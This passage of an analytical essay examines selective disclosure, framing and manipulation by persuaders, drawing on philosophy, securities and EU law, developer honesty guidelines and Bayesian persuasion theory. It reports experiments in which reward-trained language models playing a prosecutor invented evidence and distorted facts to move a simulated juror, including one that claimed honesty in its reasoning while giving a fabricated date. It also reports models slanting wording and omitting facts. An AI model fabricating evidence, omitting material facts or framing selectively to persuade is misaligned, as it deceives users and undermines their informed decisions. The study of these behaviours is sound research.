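2. She believes that the thesis is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, out of concern that it could mislead him.
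5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

According to Breakey, Anna wrongs Bob in several ways. Bob presumably wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant, so he hasn't consented to her filtering it. Her method depends on his not knowing about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". She also disrespects Bob as a thinker by bypassing his reasoning when she could have given him the facts and argued about what they show. Finally, she takes over a decision about his life that is his to make, and she wouldn't be entitled to do that even if she reasoned better than he does.

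Bob may end up with a true belief that is easy to overturn. If someone else tells him the missing facts, he won't know how to answer them, and he may stop trusting Anna as well.

Anna may also be wrong. Suppose Bob would reach the right answer three times in four if he heard everything, but always adopts Anna's view if she filters the facts. Her filtering makes him more accurate only if she is right more than three times in four. She will be confident that she is, but Breakey points out that people systematically overrate their own rationality, and those who filter facts for others have the same biases as everyone else.

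The philosopher Stephen John, writing about climate science, makes the most serious case for filtering. He argues that laypeople have an idealized picture of how scientists work. When they learn about ordinary but messy practices, such as excluding some data, they wrongly conclude that the results are unsound. Scientists may therefore help the public by not disclosing these practices. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as things for someone else to adjust, even if the purpose is good. He allows an exception for rare emergencies. He also allows parents and teachers to filter what children hear, because children have less autonomy to respect and will later be able to judge the filtering for themselves.

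### What the listener expects

Breakey's fifth condition separates the prosecutor from Anna, because the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor works and so has a compelling reason to expect selection. For similar reasons, it isn't rational manipulation when a lawyer argues one side in court, or when a scientist declines to discuss conspiracy theories. Breakey also lists politicians and salespeople among those we expect to give only one side, although they still mustn't lie. A speaker who runs out of time for the other side also has a good excuse, but it weakens as the conversation gets longer.

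The car seller might use this to defend himself, since everyone knows what car sellers are like. The defense is fair for his remarks about the smooth ride, but it works less well for his answer about the cold start, because the buyer had asked directly whether the car had ever had problems. He presented a fact about last week as an answer, and she had reason to take it as one.

It is often unclear what a chatbot's user should expect from it. In Breakey's example, a doctor recommends a treatment, and the patient may see the doctor as an advocate for that treatment or as someone with a duty to raise everything relevant. Breakey thinks manipulation becomes possible when the two sides understand the conversation differently. The shoppers in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues were in this position, because they asked an assistant for help without being told that it had instructions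 to steer them toward sponsored titles.

A clear notice would give users a reason to expect selective disclosure, so the disclosure would no longer count as rational manipulation under Breakey's definition. But the notice might do much less to protect them. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told people beforehand that a model would try to change their minds, those people changed their beliefs nearly as much as people who hadn't been told. A company could therefore avoid Breakey's definition with a label that leaves most of the influence in place. So it seems better to ask whether listeners actually allow for the selection than whether they have a reason to.

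### Different truths for different people

A persuader who talks to many people can mislead them about himself by choosing which arguments each person sees. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) imagines an honest politician, Peter, who uses only sound arguments based on evidence. Peter collects data on voters and shows each one only the arguments most likely to persuade them. Voters who strongly oppose one of his policies see his arguments for a different one.

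To explain the problem, Mitchell uses the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. If a driver asks you the way to the station and you direct him down a one-way street he can't enter, everything you say may be true, but he will assume you would have mentioned the restriction. Mitchell argues that voters likewise assume Peter would have mentioned any issue he cared about, so each mistakes a partial picture of him for the whole.

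Lack of space doesn't excuse Peter's omissions, because his campaign could have used its repeat advertisements to show each voter the remaining arguments instead of the same few.

Breakey's remark about politicians seems to support the opposite conclusion, since voters expect campaigns to be one-sided. But voters may expect a politician to leave out his opponent's arguments without expecting him to leave out some of his own. A voter who knows that every advertisement is biased may still assume that her neighbors see the same ones. This was mostly true when campaigns ran on posters and television. A model that writes a new argument for every user makes the assumption false by default, and a user couldn't discover this from any single conversation.

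### Reframing what someone already knows

The fund seller falls outside Breakey's definition because he suppresses nothing. Breakey says that putting one's best evidence first, or framing an argument around it, isn't rational manipulation, although it can be wrong for other reasons. The definition does cover burying a fact in the fine print so that nobody notices it.

In tests by Giannouris and colleagues, language models with an institution to please hardly ever dropped a fact from a short list, but they did change the order and the wording. If manipulation is defined only as suppressing facts, almost none of this behavior would count.

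Some philosophers think that framing can't be manipulative when it is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if she says that 90 percent survive than if she says that 10 percent die. Even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this view with the example of a man riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the surgeon has to frame the operation somehow, but she doesn't have to choose the frame for its effect on the patient's decision.

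Framing isn't always manipulative either. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, yet they don't obviously manipulate him. One plausible difference is that the pictures bring his attention closer to what matters for his decision, while the fund seller draws the investor's attention away from the role of luck. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's framing component measures how much worse off the investor is as a result.

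### Legal rules on half-truths

Philosophers disagree, but lawmakers and developers already use various working standards. US securities law distinguishes half-truths from silence. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits people who trade in securities from making false statements about material facts, or from omitting a material fact if the omission makes what they did say misleading.

The US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulfur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and Macquarie's share price fell 41 percent.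 An investor sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

The Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose. They have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Quoting an earlier case, the Court described a half-truth as a statement of "the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

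If securities law covered car sales, the seller's answer about the cold start would be a half-truth, and he would have been safer saying nothing. A chatbot rarely has that option, because when it omits facts, it is nearly always answering a question. Under a similar rule, the test would usually be whether the omission makes the answer misleading.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers businesses dealing with consumers, goes further. A business violates it by omitting material information that average consumers need for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change their decision. The omission doesn't have to distort any particular statement. The directive also prohibits presenting accurate information in a way that is likely to deceive consumers and change their decisions, so it covers some framing.

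Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if it meets two other conditions. The system must materially distort people's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that talked people out of medical treatment by leaving out its benefits, but probably not one that steered shoppers toward a sponsored e-book, because the harm would be too small.

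### Developers' rules for their models

AI developers hold their models to a stricter standard in their published guidelines. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models prohibits lying and also creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. It also suggests a test much like Breakey's sunlight test, which is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models by default not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also told them not to pursue an agenda of their own through selective emphasis or omission.

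The car seller's answer would violate the standards in both documents, even without proof of harm. Both documents allow more when the user knows what she is getting. Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay for someone who asks for one. That person isn't misled, but the people she sends it to may be, since they can't see what she asked for.

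Each of these standards requires someone to decide which missing facts matter. An auditor can test this by telling similar listeners the missing facts and counting how many change their decision, which is close to the test in the EU directive. If 50 of 100 buyers would buy the car after hearing the seller's answer, but only 15 would after also hearing about the breakdowns, his omission accounts for 35 of his 50 sales.

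## Changing what the persuader gains from misleading

The car seller makes 35 more sales in every hundred by leaving out the breakdowns. Any rule against misleading buyers has to outweigh that gain. If the persuader is a trained model, its developer can reduce the gain by changing the reward. Buyers can reduce it by responding differently to what they hear. Competitors and disclosure laws can also reduce it.

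### Changing the reward

Wei and colleagues, whose prosecutor models learned to invent evidence, tried several ways to stop them and tested each on the stubborn juror. The simplest was a prompt that defined all 42 persuasion strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training, this prompt lowered the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6 percent for Qwen3-4B and 14 percent for Qwen3-8B.

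They then added examples of good conduct. On 200 of the training cases, either the model itself or a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, played the prosecutor. From each model's games, they kept 614 in which the auditing model found no misconduct, and trained the prosecutor to imitate them. Misaligned strategies fell by 19 percent when Qwen3-4B learned from its own games and by 45 percent when it learned from GPT-5.4-mini's. For Qwen3-8B, the reductions were 27 and 16 percent, respectively.

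The improvement faded once the models began training on the outcome reward, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the rest. Overlooking the rules does not fully explain this decline. In a case about an assault on 3 November 1849, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then gave the juror a letter with an invented date, 1 November, which it described as a week before the assault.

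What worked better was to charge for misconduct. The new reward was

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the auditing model finds misaligned strategy $k$ anywhere in the game and 0 if it doesn't. The rest is the old reward: the rise in the juror's belief plus a small score for format. These are the changes after 200 training steps, with the rules in the prompt throughout.

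| Preparation before the penalty | Misaligned strategies: Qwen3-4B | Misaligned strategies: Qwen3-8B | Shift in juror's belief: Qwen3-4B | Shift in juror's belief: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Imitating GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Training on the outcome alone, with the ordinary prompt, had increased the shift in belief by about 76 and 132 percent, so the penalty removed much of that gain. The stronger model's examples recovered some of it, probably because they showed the prosecutor honest arguments it hadn't found itself. The prosecutor's own clean games made little difference once the penalty was in place.

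Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as telling the juror which verdict to reach. Inventing and distorting evidence were harder to get rid of. The form of the penalty may be partly responsible, because a prosecutor loses 0.3 for inventing evidence whether it does so once or six times in a game. After inventing a witness, it can invent a bank record with no further penalty. Even the first invention benefits the prosecutor if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 30 percentage points. Penalizing each invented fact separately would at least make later inventions add to the penalty.

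Wei and colleagues also trained models to label claims from their own cases as true or false, while still rewarding them for persuading the juror. The models became almost perfect at recognizing fabrications but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced misconduct without making the models noticeably better at recognizing fabrications.

### What a penalty for falsehood leaves untouched

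A penalty for detectable falsehoods could lead a persuader to omit facts rather than be candid. Suppose a juror initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. That estimate would rise to 30 percent if the juror read the whole file, to 70 percent if the juror heard only the incriminating items, and to 95 percent if the prosecutor also added a forged confession.

| What the prosecutor presents | Juror's final belief | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty of 0.3 for falsehood |
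|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the incriminating items | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The incriminating items and a forged confession | 95% | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The penalty makes selecting evidence more profitable than forging it. But no penalty for falsehood would make this prosecutor present the whole file, because selection involves nothing false and earns 0.40 more than full disclosure.

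Wei and colleagues don't count omissions, so their results can't show whether the penalty makes models omit more. They print two rounds of the sailor's case as argued by a model trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples. This prosecutor invented no confession and no video, and the juror still went from 10 percent to 35 and then to 82. It left out the wife's testimony that she had put the bag on her own bed in both rounds. The model without the penalty also left this out, so the example suggests only that the penalty didn't prevent the omission, not that it caused it.

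Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to testing the shift. They told GPT-4o to be accurate while it promoted conspiracy theories, and it kept about two fifths of its persuasive effect. But they only gave it an instruction. A model trained against a penalty over thousands of games might become much better at persuading by the means the penalty still allows. Testing this would require training models with and without the penalty and comparing how much evidence of innocence each leaves out.

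A developer could also reward the prosecutor for accuracy instead of for how far the juror's belief moves. A second juror would read the whole file, and the prosecutor would earn more the closer the first juror's belief came to the second's. In the example, presenting everything would make the two beliefs match, while selecting evidence would leave them 40 points apart and forging it would leave them 65 points apart. This reward would discourage omission and slanted framing as well as lies, without anyone having to list forbidden tactics. It requires a file that contains everything relevant and a second juror who reads it well. It would also make the prosecutor a neutral adviser, which a company that trains a model to sell things probably doesn't want.

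### A judge who demands more

Users can't change a model's reward, but they can change what it takes to convince them. Suppose the judge still considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, but commits in advance to convict only when she is at least 90 percent sure of guilt. The prosecutor can then win a conviction in at most 33.3 percent of cases, which is the prior divided by the judge's threshold, $0.3/0.9$. Of every hundred defendants, 30 are guilty and convicted, 3.3 are innocent and convicted, and 66.7 are innocent and go free. The judge is right in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent with a threshold of 0.5. For any threshold $t$ of at least 0.5, her share of correct verdicts is $1.3-0.3/t$.

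If the judge's stubbornness works, she loses nothing by it. The prosecutor's new investigation leaves her either certain of innocence or 90 percent sure of guilt, so she never has to acquit someone she thinks is probably guilty.

If the judge demands certainty, as the formula recommends, she will be right every time only if the prosecutor has a perfect test. Suppose the best available test flags every guilty defendant and 5 percent of innocent ones. A positive result then makes guilt 89.6 percent likely, so a judge committed to convicting only at 90 percent or higher would acquit everyone and be right in only 70 cases out of 100.

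Her threat also has to be believable. She loses nothing by rejecting the prosecutor's old investigation, but he can test her with one that leaves her 70 percent sure of guilt. If she gives in, she convicts 43 percent of defendants and is right in 87 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent if she keeps her word and acquits everyone. The more accurate the investigation he offers, the more accuracy she loses by refusing it, so he can reasonably expect her to settle for less than 90 percent certainty.

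A judge who hears many cases can gain by holding out. Compared with giving in, each month of refusal lowers her accuracy by 17 points, and each month after the prosecutor yields raises it by 9.5, so she makes up for one month's refusal in just under two months. She could also give up the choice, for instance if a statute fixed the standard of proof. A single shopper has neither option, because a company won't redesign its chatbot for her, but a large employer choosing an assistant for its staff might have enough influence to bargain.

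In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) center their account of persuasion on this kind of bargaining. They argue that the Sender has two advantages that economists usually treat as one: he knows more, and he makes the first offer. Once he has committed to a policy, a rational Receiver does best to accept it, but if she commits first, he has to meet her terms.

Like Li and colleagues, they use the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer, with a third of the students excellent. The professor gains 1 for every student hired, while the employer gains 1 for each excellent hire and loses 1 for each weak one. If the professor praises all the excellent students and a fraction $\eta$ of the weak ones, and the employer hires everyone he praises, their average payoffs are

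$$\text{professor: }\frac{1+2\eta}{3}\qquad\text{employer: }\frac{1-2\eta}{3}$$

The professor would choose $\eta=1/2$, which gives him 2/3 and the employer nothing. One rule that Lin and colleagues suggest is that the Receiver follows the advice only if she gains at least as much from it as the Sender does. The professor can satisfy this rule only by being completely honest ($\eta=0$), which gives him and the employer 1/3 each.

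To test their account, Lin and colleagues had language models play the two roles, after checking which models could solve bargaining problems with known answers. OpenAI's o3 was one of two that passed. In repeated persuasion games where the same party always proposed the policy, the proposer averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the parties took turns proposing, the one whose proposal succeeded got 0.49, between an even split and taking everything. They ran each version only 12 times, and the prompts told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the results are better evidence about the theory's logic than about how users would behave.

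### Adding a rival

A defense lawyer who can order his own tests removes the prosecutor's advantage completely. When the prosecutor's investigation returns "guilty" for 60 defendants, half of them innocent, the defender can order a conclusive test of all 60 and free the 30 innocent ones. The prosecutor can't undo this, because he can add information but not remove it.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) turns this into a general test. An arrangement can last only if each Sender's payoff plot touches its own concave closure at every belief the Receiver might end up with. Otherwise, some Sender could gain by splitting the Receiver's belief further. The prosecutor's plot steps up at 0.5, and the defender's steps down there.

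| Judge's belief in guilt | Does the prosecutor gain by revealing more? | Does the defender gain by revealing more? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| Above 0 and below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 up to just below 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No |

The judge ends up assigning each defendant a probability of guilt of either 0 or 1. The judge therefore learns the truth about every defendant and convicts only the 30 percent who are guilty, although neither lawyer cares about the truth.

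For this to work, each Sender must be able, on his own, to add any information he likes to whatever his rivals reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that under this condition, competing Senders reveal no less than they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. It also shows that without some such condition, competition can make the Receiver either better or worse informed.

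A rival with limited means may achieve very little. Suppose the defense can run only an alibi check, and always runs it. The check clears three in five innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor kept his old policy, convictions would fall from 60 to 42 in every hundred. But he can respond by not investigating. The check then leaves 30 guilty and 28 innocent defendants, and the judge, now 52 percent sure of guilt, convicts all 58.

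Adding a second persuader may not help either if both want the same thing. Two prosecutors who both want convictions can leave the 60 percent policy in place, since neither gains by revealing more. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither could hide what the other revealed, but both would prefer the 60 percent policy.

Two competing shops have a reason to mislead less if each profits only from its own sales. Under the shop assistant's best policy, customers gain nothing on average from his advice. A competitor who recommended the same product to 9 unsuited customers in every hundred instead of 10 would leave customers slightly better off and could attract them all. The first shop would then have to go down to 8, and so on until neither recommended the product to anyone it didn't suit. This works only if customers know how often each shop misleads them.

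In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single Sender with two opposed Senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two Senders revealed more and the Receivers earned more, but the Receivers didn't get the full information that the theory predicts.

### Competition between AI systems

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when a set of biased AI providers can serve her as well as one that shares her goals. Let $u(a,y)$ be her payoff from action $a$ in state $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the payoff of provider $i$. They require weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant $c$ such that

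$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every action and state. In words, some weighted average of the providers' interests must come close to hers, even if no single provider's does.

If a perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action, then in any equilibrium she gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what that model would give her. If one provider switched to the aligned model's policy, she would learn her best action, whichever provider it was. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Her payoff is roughly an average of theirs, so she can't gain much from the switch either, which means she is already doing almost as well as she could. The same guarantee holds even if an aligned model couldn't teach her everything, as long as she evaluates the providers first and then uses only the best one.

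Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models made by competing drug companies. Each model's objective combines the patient's benefit with a bonus for its maker's drug. With two companies, the average of the two objectives is the patient's benefit plus the same small bonus for either drug, so the bias cancels, but only if the patient needs one of the drugs. If the best treatment is no drug, both objectives are biased toward prescribing one. Every average of them is too, so competition between sellers does not remove a bias they all share.

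The prosecutor and the defender don't meet the condition. Neither cares whether the defendant is guilty, so no average of their interests depends on guilt. The best available $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which guarantees the judge an accuracy of only $1-2\times0.5=0$ or more. Yet competition between the two reveals everything, so rivals can protect a user without meeting the condition.

To see how often real interests might fit this condition, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 reworded versions of a prompt to rate films and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted average had a squared error about 71 percent lower than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so a user couldn't get the same benefit by asking many chatbots and averaging their answers equally. In the theory, competition among providers gives the user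 the benefit without her knowing the weights, but she must know every provider's policy, use each one optimally and update correctly. The providers must also keep to their policies and reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

### Requiring disclosure

Where rivals can't or won't reveal the missing facts, the law could require persuaders to do so. A duty to disclose known facts that weaken their case would force the car seller to mention the breakdowns and the Old Bailey prosecutor to mention the wife's testimony. This duty goes further than a ban on half-truths, which a seller can satisfy by saying nothing.

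Such a duty covers only what the persuader knows. The original prosecutor reports everything he finds, but he chose an investigation that would never reveal which of the people it flagged were innocent. A company could do something similar by leaving complaints and return rates out of its chatbot's prompt. The chatbot could then disclose every fact it had been given and still mislead people. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover what the company knows, and perhaps what it could easily have found out.

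A seller can also comply by burying the breakdowns among forty other facts, so the duty works better if it requires him to put first the facts most likely to change the buyer's mind. He could still slant the wording, as the models tested by Giannouris and colleagues did even when they left nothing out.

Publishing the persuader's policy addresses a different problem, the user who believes too much. If a prosecutor who calls everyone guilty has to publish that policy, a judge who used to trust him learns to ignore him, and her correct verdicts rise from 30 in a hundred to 70. He will then switch to his best policy, under which she still gets 70 right, so publication protects her from lies but not from skilful selection. It would help to publish what the policy implies as well, for example that "half of the people we call guilty are innocent", because a judge who neglects base rates could use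 that without applying Bayes' rule.

Evidence from another source can help the judge reach more than 70 correct verdicts in every hundred cases. Suppose she can order the ordinary laboratory test herself, and it is right 80 percent of the time for both guilty and innocent defendants. If the prosecutor sees her result before he designs his investigation, he can win 50 convictions in every hundred cases. She convicts all 38 defendants who test positive, and he persuades her to convict 12 of the others, including 6 who are innocent.

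If the prosecutor has to design his investigation without seeing the judge's test result, he can win only 43 percent of cases. His best design leaves her, before she looks at her test, 20 percent sure of guilt in five cases out of six and 80 percent sure in the sixth. When she is 20 percent sure, a positive test raises her to exactly 50 percent and she convicts. When she is 80 percent sure, she convicts even if the test is negative.

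She is right in 80 cases out of 100 either way, the same as if she used her own test and ignored him. But she has to control the test herself. A shopper who asks a sponsored chatbot to look up independent reviews still lets the seller decide which ones she reads.
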